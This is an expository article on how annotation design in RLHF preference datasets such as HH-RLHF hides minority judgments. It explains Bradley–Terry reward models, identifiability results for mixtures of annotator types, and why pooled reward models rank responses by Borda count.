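# Annotation design and minority judgments in preference data

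## How judgments are collected and turned into a reward model

Preference data record which responses people chose when comparing responses from a language model. Developers use these data in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a language model to produce the kind of response people tend to choose. The people who make the choices, called annotators, often disagree. Annotation design is the set of decisions that shape how their disagreement is recorded: how many annotators judge each comparison, how many comparisons each annotator judges, and whether the record shows who judged what. Depending on these decisions, a judgment that few annotators share may be traceable to the people who made it or indistinguishable from an accidental click.

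### From choices to scores

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the technique, known as RLHF, in three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions. They then collect preference data and use it to train a reward model, which scores each response. Finally, they sample responses from the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model toward higher scores. Comparisons suit this process because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. RLHF was central to the success of ChatGPT and is now one of several stages of training.

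In a typical comparison, an annotator reads a prompt and two candidate responses and picks the better one. Many projects also ask how much better it is, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Most developers then discard the degree and keep only the winner, so weak and strong preferences usually look the same in the training data. Meta used the strength of preference in training Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 because the gains had shrunk. The winning response was only judged better than the alternative and may still be incorrect.

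The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual preference record as a triple of the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. This format has no field for the annotator. The textbook also cautions that annotators judge under instructions and time pressure and within a cultural context, and that two reasonable annotators may disagree.

To turn triples into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. Zermelo introduced it in 1929 to estimate the strength of players, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, according to the survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

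$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. For each triple, training penalises it by the loss

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

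The loss is 0.13 if the chosen response scores two points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss over all triples.

If four annotators judge the same pair and three choose A while one chooses B, the total loss on these four triples is lowest when the predicted probability of A is three quarters. This means A leads by log 3, or about 1.1 points. The fourth annotator's judgment only makes A's lead somewhat smaller.

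The last step, training the model against these scores, can shrink the minority's share much further. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) write the standard goal of this step as the expected score minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting model. The optimal model multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, where r is the response's score, apart from a common factor. If three quarters of annotators prefer response A to response B, A's score leads by log 3. When the starting model is equally likely to produce either response and β = 1, the trained model produces A three times as often as B, matching the annotators' choices. With β = 0.1, the ratio is 3 to the tenth power, or about 59,000 to one, so users would almost never see the response that a quarter of the annotators preferred.

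The loss used to train the reward model doesn't include who made each choice. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, liken ignoring this information to assuming a single user whose preferences equal the population's average. They illustrate the problem with a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other. A model that always gives the majority's response leaves 49% of people dissatisfied every time, while one that mixes the two responses in proportion leaves everyone dissatisfied about half the time.

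For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had annotators rank between four and nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Lambert explains that a reward model overfits if developers treat these pairs as unrelated, so OpenAI weighted them to give each prompt one grouped update. The usual loss has no similar adjustment for judgments from the same annotator, so someone who judges a thousand comparisons has a thousand times the weight of someone who judges one.

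### The annotation table

Who judged what fits naturally into a grid, the annotation table, with one row per annotator and one column per comparison. Each filled cell is one judgment. Let N be the number of comparisons, J the number of annotators, K the average number of annotators per comparison, and M the average number of judgments per annotator. Counting the filled cells column by column gives N × K. Counting them row by row gives J × M. Both counts cover the same cells, so

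$$N \times K = J \times M.$$

Each judgment costs money, so the budget fixes the total number of judgments. A budget of 12,000 judgments can cover 12,000 comparisons once or 1,200 comparisons ten times. Either way, 12 people can make 1,000 judgments each, or 1,200 people can make ten each.

In a small example, four annotators, Ines, Jonas, Mira and Omar, are available for six comparisons, and the budget allows 12 judgments. Ines, Jonas and Mira would choose response A in every comparison, and Omar would always choose B. The analyst does not know this and sees only the 12 collected judgments.

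In a half-dense layout, all four people judge the same three comparisons, and nobody judges the rest:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | A | A | A | · | · | · |
| Jonas | A | A | A | · | · | · |
| Mira | A | A | A | · | · | · |
| Omar | B | B | B | · | · | · |

Omar's dissent and its regularity are easy to see. The drawback is that half of the comparisons have no judgments. If the analyst discards the empty columns, the result is a dense, or fully crossed, design, in which every annotator judges every comparison.

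A sparse layout spreads the judgments over all six comparisons, two to each:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | A | · | A | · | A | · |
| Jonas | A | · | A | · | A | · |
| Mira | · | A | · | A | · | A |
| Omar | · | B | · | B | · | B |

Three comparisons now look unanimous and three look evenly split. Mira and Omar clearly differ, but the table doesn't show which of them is unusual, because neither shares a comparison with Ines or Jonas. Overlap, where two or more annotators judge the same comparison, occurs only within each pair of people.

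The last layout has a link set, a few comparisons that everyone judges. Here comparisons 1 and 2 serve as links, and each of the others goes to one person:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | A | A | A | · | · | · |
| Jonas | A | A | · | A | · | · |
| Mira | A | A | · | · | A | · |
| Omar | B | B | · | · | · | B |

All six comparisons have at least one judgment, and the links between annotators show that Omar departs from the other three. That helps with comparison 6, where Omar gave the only judgment and the recorded winner is the response the other three would have rejected. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus, a collection of rated online comments, uses such links on a far larger scale.

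All three layouts contain nine choices of A and three of B, so an analyst who pools the judgments and ignores names and columns gets the same totals each time.

Real tables are much emptier than these. If each comparison has one judgment, only 1/J of the table is filled, where J is the number of annotators. With a thousand annotators, that is 0.1%. Batched designs, in which a group of people judges the same block of items, fall between the extremes. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, describe a collection of 107,620 social media comments in which the same people rated each batch of 20. A person who rates one batch fills about one in 5,400 cells of their row. They add that standard practice in evaluating AI systems is to collect three to five annotations per item, without identifiers that track annotators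 across items.

How to spend the budget depends on what the data are for. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on the gap between a reward model's error on its training data and its error across the whole population. For a fixed number of judgments, the bound is smallest when each judgment comes from a newly drawn person, so that M is close to 1. But when M is exactly 1, no two judgments share an annotator, so annotator identifiers can't link judgments. Finding out whether the same people dissent repeatedly requires at least two judgments from some of them, which means the same budget covers fewer people.

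### Decisions outside the table

Collectors can gather identical tables of judgments but keep different parts of them. An annotator identifier is a code that shows which judgments came from the same person. Without it, the table loses its rows, one per annotator, and only the tally in each column remains. Barreto and colleagues consider identifiers a small extra requirement, since collectors already have this information when they gather the judgments and need not reveal anyone's name. A dataset can have identifiers without traits such as age or country, or traits without identifiers. Collectors also lose less obvious details, such as which batch an item belonged to. None of the datasets assessed in *Who and What?* (2026), a study of why annotations vary, records this, and later users cannot always reconstruct it.

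Recruitment determines whose judgments a dataset can include. *Who and What?* points out that mirroring a whole population requires many annotators per batch or item. Datasets fall short of this, probably because of cost. Lambert writes that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular language models, and that it is an open question whether these workers express their own values or the ones in their instructions. He also notes that, as of 2026, no developer has released an open model with both fully open human preference data and an account of how the data were collected. The balance between human judgments and judgments by other AI systems is also unknown for the latest models. Most of what outsiders can learn about annotation design therefore comes from research datasets.

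Annotators can only choose among the responses they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model that generates the candidate responses almost never writes the religious reply, the dataset will lack the comparisons needed to distinguish these two groups, no matter how many people take part or how carefully the collector records their identities.

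### Two senses of "minority"

The word "minority" can refer to people or to opinions. A minority subgroup is a small group of annotators who share a recorded trait, such as living in the same region. A minority judgment is one that fewer people hold than hold the opposite judgment, whether or not they have anything else in common.

Most of the annotators who hold a minority judgment can be outside the subgroup that favors it. Suppose ten of 100 annotators belong to a subgroup. Six of the ten prefer response B, as do 24 of the other 90. Response B is then the minority choice overall, with 30 votes, but the majority choice within the subgroup. Four fifths of the people who prefer B are outside the subgroup, so breaking the results down by this trait would show a real difference between groups but still miss most of the dissenters.

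Survey evidence suggests that people in the same group often have different preferences. Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from five countries, to choose among responses that expressed different values, such as traditional or secular ones. Opinion varied widely within every country, and a substantial share of people held each combination of the values tested. An annotator's country therefore leaves much of their preference unexplained. To study a subgroup, a collector has to recruit enough of its members and record the trait that defines it. To find people who share an unpopular view, a collector needs several judgments from each person and an identifier that links them, but doesn't have to record traits.

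### Unidentifiable and imprecise quantities

An analyst may fail to estimate a quantity because there is too little data or because the data are the wrong kind. If there is too little data, the estimate is imprecise, and more of the same data will improve it. If the data are the wrong kind, the quantity is not identifiable, meaning that different values of it would produce exactly the same data, however much anyone collected.

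In the Bradley–Terry model, only differences between scores affect the probabilities, so scores of 0 and 1 predict the same choices as scores of 100 and 101, and no number of comparisons can determine the absolute level. Fang and colleagues add that if items fall into two sets with no comparisons between them, the items have no common ranking. Raising every score in one set by the same amount changes no prediction for a compared pair. The sparse layout above has a similar gap between two pairs of people, and a link set closes it.

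Imprecision comes from chance in which annotators are sampled. If a population is evenly divided between A and B, a random panel of four will be unanimous one time in eight. With a hundred randomly chosen annotators on the same comparison, the share who prefer A will usually be within ten percentage points of the population's share.

No such remedy exists for strength of feeling when judgments are anonymous. Suppose 32% of people rate A four points above B, and the other 68% rate it one point below. Under the Bradley–Terry model, their votes split almost evenly, as they would if everyone were indifferent, even though A leads by about 0.6 points on average. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that, without information about annotators, no method can reliably learn which response has the higher average reward. They also show that pairs of judgments by the same person are enough to estimate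 how widely rewards vary between people and make an approximate correction.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that anonymous votes also cannot reveal how much disagreement is persistent. An even split could come from two camps with firm and opposite views or from people who each choose at random. Asking the same person the same question twice distinguishes the two. In both cases, two different people disagree half the time, but people with firm views never contradict themselves, while people choosing at random do so half the time. The paper measures persistent disagreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, as twice the gap between the rate at which different people disagree and the rate at which individuals contradict themselves. This measure assumes that a person's two answers are independent given their stable preference, so an annotator who remembers the earlier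 answer would make disagreement look more persistent than it is.

Even with the right kind of data, a precise estimate can require many judgments. The error bound of Saravanan and colleagues guarantees an estimate within 0.2 of the true value, with 95% probability, from about 880 repeated pairs and 3,500 single judgments on one comparison. This is a worst-case guarantee, so smaller samples may often be enough. Still, with three to five judgments per comparison, an analyst has little choice but to pool evidence across comparisons, which means assuming that people who disagree on one comparison disagree in a related way on others.

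## HH-RLHF: one anonymous label per comparison

HH-RLHF, the "helpful and harmless" dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, has a very simple sparse design. In a comparison of open preference datasets, Zhang and colleagues report that it contains 169,352 comparisons, all in English, from 115 annotators. One annotator judged each prompt, and the release doesn't show which one.

In the notation of the annotation table, N is 169,352, K is 1 and J is 115. The average number of judgments per annotator, M, is therefore 169,352 divided by 115, or about 1,470.

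With 1,470 judgments from each person, an analyst could have studied individual annotators if the release had linked each judgment to the person who made it. The analyst could have estimated how often an annotator picks the longer response to within about 2.6 percentage points, and the difference between two annotators to within about 3.6 points. These estimates assume that Anthropic assigned comparisons at random. Because no two annotators judged the same prompt, the analyst would have had to compare them using features that recur across prompts, such as response length.

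The comparisons may also be spread very unevenly around this average. Zhang and colleagues list the median number per annotator as unknown. If 20 people judged four fifths of the comparisons, they would have judged almost 6,800 each, and the other 95 people about 360 each. The preferences of those 20 people would then dominate any reward model trained on the data, and nobody outside Anthropic could detect it.

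A single label doesn't show whether it is a majority or a minority judgment. Suppose that in every comparison, 74% of people would prefer the more popular response. About 44,000 of the 169,352 labels would then be minority judgments, with nothing to distinguish them from the rest.

HH-RLHF is now a historical dataset, so it can't show what developers collect today. According to Lambert's textbook, the balance between human and model-written labels behind the latest models is unknown. Single labels persist in some settings, and *Users as Annotators* (2025) shows why. It studies labels from people who choose between two responses while using a chat service. The platform can't freely assign one user's prompts to other people, so a pair of responses often has only one label. To estimate how users behave without overlapping labels, the paper's method has two different language models write the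 responses and uses the asymmetry between them.

Labels from a model judge with fixed instructions contain no information about how much people differ, however many it writes, because the judge fills only one row of the annotation table. In their training experiments, Zhang and colleagues had a judge based on OpenAI's GPT-4o choose the response that better fitted a given value. On 120 comparisons labeled by hand, the judge was right 86% of the time for secular versus traditional values and 78% of the time for self-expression versus survival.

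### Two worlds with the same labels

Suppose that a large number of randomly chosen people compare the same two responses, once each, and 74% choose response 1. In a uniform world, everyone is alike, and each person chooses response 1 with probability 0.74. In a divided world, 80% of people choose response 1 with probability 0.9, and the other 20% choose it with probability 0.1. The chance that a randomly drawn person in the divided world chooses response 1 is

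$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74.$$

The worlds also agree on the probability of every possible dataset. If each label comes from a newly drawn person, a particular sequence of n labels with k for response 1 has probability

$$0.74^{k} \times 0.26^{\,n-k}$$

in both worlds. A million labels are therefore no better than ten at telling them apart. This assumes that nothing else in the file, such as the order of the records, gives away which labels came from the same person. HH-RLHF offers even less than this example, since it has one label per comparison and doesn't reveal the 74% either.

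The table below compares the two worlds. A person's lead is the number of points by which they rate response 1 above response 2 under the Bradley–Terry model, so someone who prefers response 1 with probability 0.9 has a lead of log 9, or about 2.2.

| | Uniform world | Divided world |
|---|---|---|
| Share of labels for response 1 | 74% | 74% |
| Lead in a reward model fitted to the labels | 1.05 | 1.05 |
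| Average of people's own leads | 1.05 | 1.32 |
| Variance of people's own leads | 0 | 3.09 |
| People who usually choose response 2 | none | 20% |

In the uniform world, everyone shares the same preference, and a label for response 2 is a chance departure from it. In the divided world, more than two thirds of the labels for response 2 come from the fifth of the population who choose it nine times out of ten. A developer would want to treat these cases differently, but could tell them apart only with judgments linked to the same person.

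Saravanan and colleagues work out everything that a given vote share leaves open. On their scale from 0 to 1, persistent disagreement is 0 in the uniform world and 0.41 in the divided one. They also allow for people who have no preference but must pick a response anyway. Let μ be the share of labels for response 1 minus the share for response 2, α the proportion of answers that would have been a tie or an abstention, and τ the persistent disagreement. Their Theorem 3.1 states that anonymous labels are compatible with every combination that satisfies

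$$\alpha \le 1-|\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2,$$

and with no others. Here μ is 0.48, so persistent disagreement could be anywhere from 0 to 0.77. At the upper end, 74% of people always choose response 1 and 26% always choose response 2.

The share without a preference could be as high as 52%. In that case, 48% of people would always choose response 1, the other 52% would toss a coin, and response 1 would again get 74% of the labels. Every label for response 2 would come from someone with no preference. The theorem assumes that the coin is fair. If people without a preference tended to pick, say, the response on the left, the labels would be even harder to interpret.

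Any procedure for guessing the world from anonymous labels must therefore be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds. Saravanan and colleagues illustrate this problem by simulating three situations that call for different treatment: averaging out noise, personalising the response, or asking people for more information. They matched the vote shares across the three situations and gave a decision rule 512 anonymous labels per comparison, but the rule did little better than chance.

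### What anonymous labels can't reveal about rewards

Shirali and colleagues show that the same obstacle arises even when a developer doesn't need to know who disagrees and only wants the trained model to give the response that is best on average. They define that response as the one with the highest average reward across types of users, where users of the same type have similar rewards.

Shirali and colleagues defend this target by arguing that choices depend only on differences between rewards, so adding a constant to all of one type's rewards shouldn't affect the final ranking. Under mild conditions, only weighted sums meet this requirement, which excludes rules such as maximising the reward of the worst-off type. They weight people equally but accept that policymakers may have reasons to give disadvantaged people more weight.

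Their Proposition 5.1 is the result mentioned earlier, that anonymous data can't reveal the ranking of responses by average reward. It applies whenever there are at least two responses and two types of users, and the probability of choosing a response changes continuously with its lead in reward over the other. To count as learning the ranking, a method only has to beat chance by some fixed margin. The number of labels it needs may depend on the average rewards, but not on how rewards are distributed among people.

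Anonymous labels alone can't determine which response has the higher average reward, even for a single pair. In the earlier example, where a 32% minority strongly prefers A, A has the higher average reward but gets 49.7% of the votes. If everyone instead rated B about 0.01 points above A, A would get the same share of votes, but B would have the higher average reward.

The paper's shortest proof replaces most of a population with indifferent people. Suppose everyone rates response 1 one point above response 2, so that 73% choose response 1. Now suppose nine tenths of them are indifferent and the rest rate response 1 ten points higher. The average lead is still one point, but the share choosing response 1 falls to 55%. If only one person in a hundred has a preference, with a lead of 100 points, the share is 50.5%. With one in a thousand and a lead of 1,000 points, it is 50.05%.

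Distinguishing these shares from an even split takes roughly 400, 40,000 and 4 million labels, respectively. No single number of labels is enough for every population with an average lead of one point. The same dilution works for a population that favors response 2, so the labels from both populations can be arbitrarily close to coin tosses. To beat chance on both, a method would have to return each of two opposite rankings more than half the time from the same data, which is impossible.

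Another proof in the paper uses Arrow's impossibility theorem from voting theory. If a reliable method existed, it could serve as a voting rule that treats all responses alike, decides each pair from the votes on that pair alone, and almost always produces a consistent ranking. A robust version of Arrow's theorem implies that such a rule must come close to letting one voter decide everything. Ranking by average reward does not give one voter that much power, so no reliable method can exist.

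Shirali and colleagues also construct populations in which even unlimited data wouldn't help. They start with two equally large types who prefer one response with probabilities of 2/3 + τ and 2/3 − τ, where τ is a number below 1/3. The response gets two thirds of the votes whatever τ is, but its average lead in reward grows from 0.69 points when τ is close to zero to 1.41 when τ is 0.3. They then add copies of these types with the responses swapped, which produces a population that splits evenly on every pair although one response has the highest average reward. This takes four types for two responses and twelve for three.

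Proposition 5.2 concerns how widely rewards vary between people. According to the proposition, no M-estimator can consistently estimate the variance of people's leads without annotator information. An M-estimator chooses the estimate with the lowest total penalty, summed over all judgments. Maximum likelihood and training with the usual reward-model loss are both examples. An estimator is consistent if its estimate approaches the truth as data accumulate.

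An M-estimator's penalty for a judgment depends on the two responses and the choice, but not on the person who made it. With unlimited data, the only feature of the population that affects the total penalty is therefore the share of people who choose each response. That share is 74% in both the uniform and the divided world, so an M-estimator must produce the same estimate in both, although the true variance is 0 in the uniform world and 3.09 in the divided one.

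These are worst-case results, and the practical loss may be modest. Shirali and colleagues tested this on the texts of HH-RLHF, replacing the original labels with choices by three simulated types of users, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. They first gave each pair one label from a random type, as in an anonymous dataset. A reward model trained on these labels agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, agreed on 67.4%.

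They then drew a choice from each of the three types, redrawing until all three agreed, and used that choice as the label. Agreement with the average reward rose to 93.9% for the reward model and 71.7% for DPO. Unanimous choices help because, under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a unanimous group has chosen response 1 is a logistic function of the sum of its members' reward differences between the two responses. A mixed population's vote share isn't related to the average in such a simple way.

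This gain requires many judgments, because people drawn one from each camp of the divided world agree on only 18% of pairs. Shirali and colleagues also prove that, with more than three types, any loss that trains the language model directly and is guaranteed to reach the best average reward must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. To use dissenting judgments, a developer would have to train a reward model for each type and average the scores. The size of the gain is specific to the simulation, in which the three types were equally common and differed over length, a preference that is easy for a model to learn. It is therefore weak evidence about moral or political disagreement.

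### Recovering hidden types from several responses

Vote shares for several responses to the same prompt can reveal more than vote shares for a single pair, as long as each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

The two worlds produce different results when a third response is added. In the divided world, the majority rates response 1 above response 2 by 2.2 points and response 2 above response 3 by the same amount, and the minority has the opposite ranking. In the uniform world, everyone rates each response 1.05 points above the next. In both worlds, 74% of people prefer 1 to 2, and 74% prefer 2 to 3. But when people compare 1 with 3, 89% choose response 1 in the uniform world, where the leads add up to 2.1 points. Only 79% do in the divided world, because the share choosing response 1 rises only from 90% to 99% in the majority and falls from 10% to 1% in the minority.

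An analyst who assumes that people follow the Bradley–Terry model could therefore detect the division without knowing who gave which label. But a population of identical people who don't follow the model, and who choose with probabilities of 74%, 74% and 79%, would produce the same labels, and anonymous data can't rule this out. Saravanan and colleagues treat each comparison separately and assume no such model, so additional responses don't narrow their range.

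Work on mixtures of Bradley–Terry models, which assume that the population consists of a few hidden types with their own scores, examines how far the approach can go. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* that a mixture of two types is generically identifiable if there are at least five responses and the analyst knows the exact vote share for every pair. "Generically" means that the shares determine both sets of scores and the size of each type, except for a set of populations with measure zero. A population with randomly drawn scores would have no chance of falling in that set. The analyst can't tell which type to call the first, but this makes no practical difference.

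Fewer than five responses are not enough because they leave more unknowns than vote shares. Only differences between scores matter, so with n responses, each of the two types has n − 1 unknown scores. The size of one type is also unknown, which makes 2n − 1 unknowns in total. Each pair of responses gives one vote share, so there are n(n − 1)/2 shares. Four responses therefore give six shares for seven unknowns, while five give ten shares for nine unknowns.

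Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution, so Zhang, Zhang and colleagues turn the problem into a system of polynomial equations. They use algebraic geometry to show that, ignoring how the types are named, if the system has exactly one solution at a single well-behaved point, it has exactly one almost everywhere. They then check such a point by computer for five responses and extend the result to more responses by induction.

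Such exceptions do exist. According to Fang and colleagues, Zhao and Xia proved in 2019, with an explicit construction, that mixtures of Bradley–Terry models are not identifiable. Their result is consistent with the later theorem because they required strict identifiability, which allows no exceptions.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) give a simple counterexample in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. They assume that a person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response, such as relevance and style, and that the weights differ between people. If half the population has one set of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite weights, every comparison splits evenly. The labels look the same whether the two halves have strong preferences, weak preferences or none.

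Two equal camps with exactly opposite tastes are unlikely, but populations close to this exception are also hard to analyse. If the camps make up 51% and 49% of the population and have nearly opposite tastes, all vote shares lie within about one percentage point of an even split. Just distinguishing a 51% share from 50% takes almost 10,000 labels. Doing this for all ten pairs among five responses to a single prompt takes about 96,000 labels, more than half the size of HH-RLHF.

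The cancellation can also occur within a larger population. Suppose 10% of people have certain tastes and another 10% have exactly the opposite tastes. Replacing all of them with indifferent people wouldn't change the vote share in any comparison. An analyst can usually rule this out by assuming there are only two types of people, but not if any distribution of tastes is allowed.

More types also require more responses. By the same count as before, ten types have 10n − 1 unknowns, so people would have to compare at least 21 responses to the same prompt, in all 210 pairings. Even that may not be enough, since Zhang, Zhang and colleagues prove their result only for two types. They also leave open whether the scores can be found with a practical amount of data and computation.

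In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) replace separate types with a joint normal distribution of people's rewards for a set of responses. Its correlations show, for example, whether people who like one response also tend to like another, which a developer needs to know to predict someone's future choices from past ones. They prove that, with three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of means and correlations produce the same vote shares on all pairs.

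This failure affects every population in the model. Once the arbitrary level and scale of the rewards are fixed, the model has n − 2 more unknowns than there are pairs. If all responses have the same mean reward, every pair splits evenly, whatever the correlations are.

### Why a third option helps

Chidambaram et al. and Cherapanamjeri et al. propose the same remedy, letting people choose the best of three responses. Suppose again that half the population rates responses 1, 2 and 3 in descending order, each 2.2 points above the next, and the other half rates them in the reverse order. Every pair splits evenly, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. But when people choose the best of all three, responses 1 and 3 get 45% each and response 2 gets 10%, whereas indifferent people would give each response a third of the votes.

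The third option helps because a person who chooses the best of three prefers it to both of the others. A single anonymous record therefore links two of that person's preferences. OpenAI's rankings for InstructGPT contain many such links, but storing each pair as a separate record loses them.

Both papers still depend on strong assumptions. Chidambaram and colleagues take their positive result from earlier work in econometrics. That result recovers the whole distribution of feature weights from one three-way choice per person, provided the relevant features are known and vary enough between responses. Their own algorithm for finding groups of users uses several judgments from each identified annotator. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues recover the means and correlations from three-way choices if rewards are normally distributed.

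Even complete rankings have limits as the number of types grows. Fang and colleagues report results for the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to rankings. If everyone ranks the same ten responses, a mixture of up to 24 types is generically identifiable. With six or more types, though, there are always some different populations that produce the same distribution of rankings.

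The results are compatible once their assumptions are compared. All concern anonymous judgments, and all except Proposition 5.1 assume the analyst knows the exact probabilities of people's choices.

| Result | Assumed population | Judgments | What they determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saravanan and colleagues, Theorem 3.1 | Any | One pair at a time | Vote share only |
| Shirali and colleagues, Proposition 5.1 | Two or more types, number unknown | Pairs, with a finite sample | Not the ranking by average reward |
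| Zhang, Zhang and colleagues | Exactly two Bradley–Terry types | All pairs among five or more responses | Both types, with rare exceptions |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | Any distribution of weights on known features | Pairs | Not the distribution |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | The same | Best of three | The distribution, under mild conditions |
| Cherapanamjeri and colleagues | Jointly normal rewards | Pairs | Not the correlations |
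| Cherapanamjeri and colleagues | The same | Best of three | Means and correlations, up to level and scale |

Anonymous comparisons can thus identify hidden types if the analyst rules out enough alternative populations in advance. This is compatible with Proposition 5.2, which shows that an M-estimator depends on the population only through vote shares. Under the theorem for two types, those shares are usually sufficient to identify the types in its restricted setting. Proposition 5.1 concerns a separate requirement, that a number of labels fixed by the average rewards be enough. Identifiability does not guarantee this, because it assumes unlimited data.

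*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) reports a small simulation in which a model recovered the separate preferences of two simulated annotators from data without annotator identifiers. The model succeeded because the researchers had built into it a correct description of the annotators' behavior, including how many there were. Nobody knows the correct description for real annotators, and anonymous labels make a guess hard to check.

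HH-RLHF is far from meeting the conditions of the theorem for two types. A prompt with two responses has one vote share and three unknowns, and the dataset contains only a single label in place of that share. An analyst could try to connect the prompts by assuming that people judge all responses by the same few features, such as length, politeness and caution, but any types found would depend on the choice of features. If the analyst left out a feature that a minority cares about, the minority's choices would look like noise.

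## A reanalysis of Pew surveys: what a pooled reward model ranks first

Anonymous labels can't show which response has the highest average reward, but a reward model trained on them still ranks the responses. With unlimited data, it ranks them by Borda count, which is the chance that a random person prefers a response to a random alternative from the dataset. Shirali and colleagues used Pew Research Center surveys to examine when this ranking differs from a ranking by average reward and how much it depends on which alternatives people compare.

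### Why training produces a Borda ranking

Suppose a prompt has several candidate responses, and the two responses in each comparison are independent random draws from them. If $q_z$ is the probability of drawing response z, the Borda count of response y is

$$B(y) = \sum_z q_z \, P(y \succ z),$$

where $P(y \succ z)$ is the share of people who prefer y to z. Drawing the same response twice counts as a tie, so $P(y \succ y)$ is one half.

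Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that the fitted scores rank responses in this order. The usual loss is lowest when, for every response y,

$$\sum_z q_z \, \sigma(r_y - r_z) = B(y).$$

The left side is the reward model's predicted win rate for y against a random alternative, and the right side is the actual win rate. If the prediction were too low, raising y's score would reduce the loss. Since the predicted win rate rises with the score, a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Zermelo's 1929 paper contains this equation for data that follow the Bradley–Terry model. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) extended the result to RLHF with annotators whose preferences differ.

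The proof assumes that each response has its own freely adjustable score. A real reward model scores all responses with the same parameters, which can distort the ranking. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, if the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, a response that everyone prefers to another can still score lower.

In a small simulation, though, training came close to the Borda ranking. Shirali and colleagues placed 40 responses on a circle and created three equally common types of users. One type liked a central response best, and the other two preferred the responses ten steps to its left and ten steps to its right. A model trained with DPO favored the central response, as the Borda count predicts, although average reward was highest near the other two favorites.

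### Three lengths of summary

Shirali and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally common types of people who compare summaries. Their rewards are:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward. But when people choose between medium and short, 73% of types A and C pick medium, as do 5% of type B, so medium gets 50.3% of the votes. It gets the same share against long, while short and long split evenly. Medium therefore has the highest Borda count, regardless of how often each length appears in the data.

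Strong preferences lose influence here because the logistic curve flattens. Type B's three-point preference for short over medium already gives short 95% of that type's votes, so doubling the gap would add less than five percentage points. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) derives a similar result for normally distributed data, in which the pooled estimate gives less weight to people who strongly favor one response.

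The fitted score of medium summaries leads by only 0.013 points. Distinguishing a 50.3% share from an even split takes almost 100,000 labels, so in a smaller dataset the order would largely be due to chance. With enough data, however, the difference can matter once a language model is trained against the scores. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write each length and the penalty weight β is 0.1. A language model trained against the fitted scores would then write medium summaries 36% of the time, compared with less than 2% if it were trained on the average rewards.

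### How pairing frequencies change the winner

In another example from the same paper, the ranking depends on how often each response appears. Two types of people are equally common and have these rewards:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Response 2 has the highest average reward and wins both of its head-to-head contests, with 50.2% against response 1 and 52% against response 3. But response 1 does better against response 3, with 57%, so it benefits when response 3 appears more often as the alternative. If responses 1 and 2 are equally common, raising response 3's share of the draws from 2% to 4% puts response 1 first.

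According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), one known weakness of the Borda count is that it can fail to rank first an option that beats every other option head to head. Hiring more annotators wouldn't help, because this occurs even with unlimited data.

In a pool of 100 candidates, the change from 2% to 4% means four versions of response 3 instead of two. Such small differences easily arise when a language model writes the candidates, since it often paraphrases the same answer many times. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, which gives less weight to responses that have many close neighbors. To use it, a developer needs a measure of similarity and so must decide which differences between responses matter.

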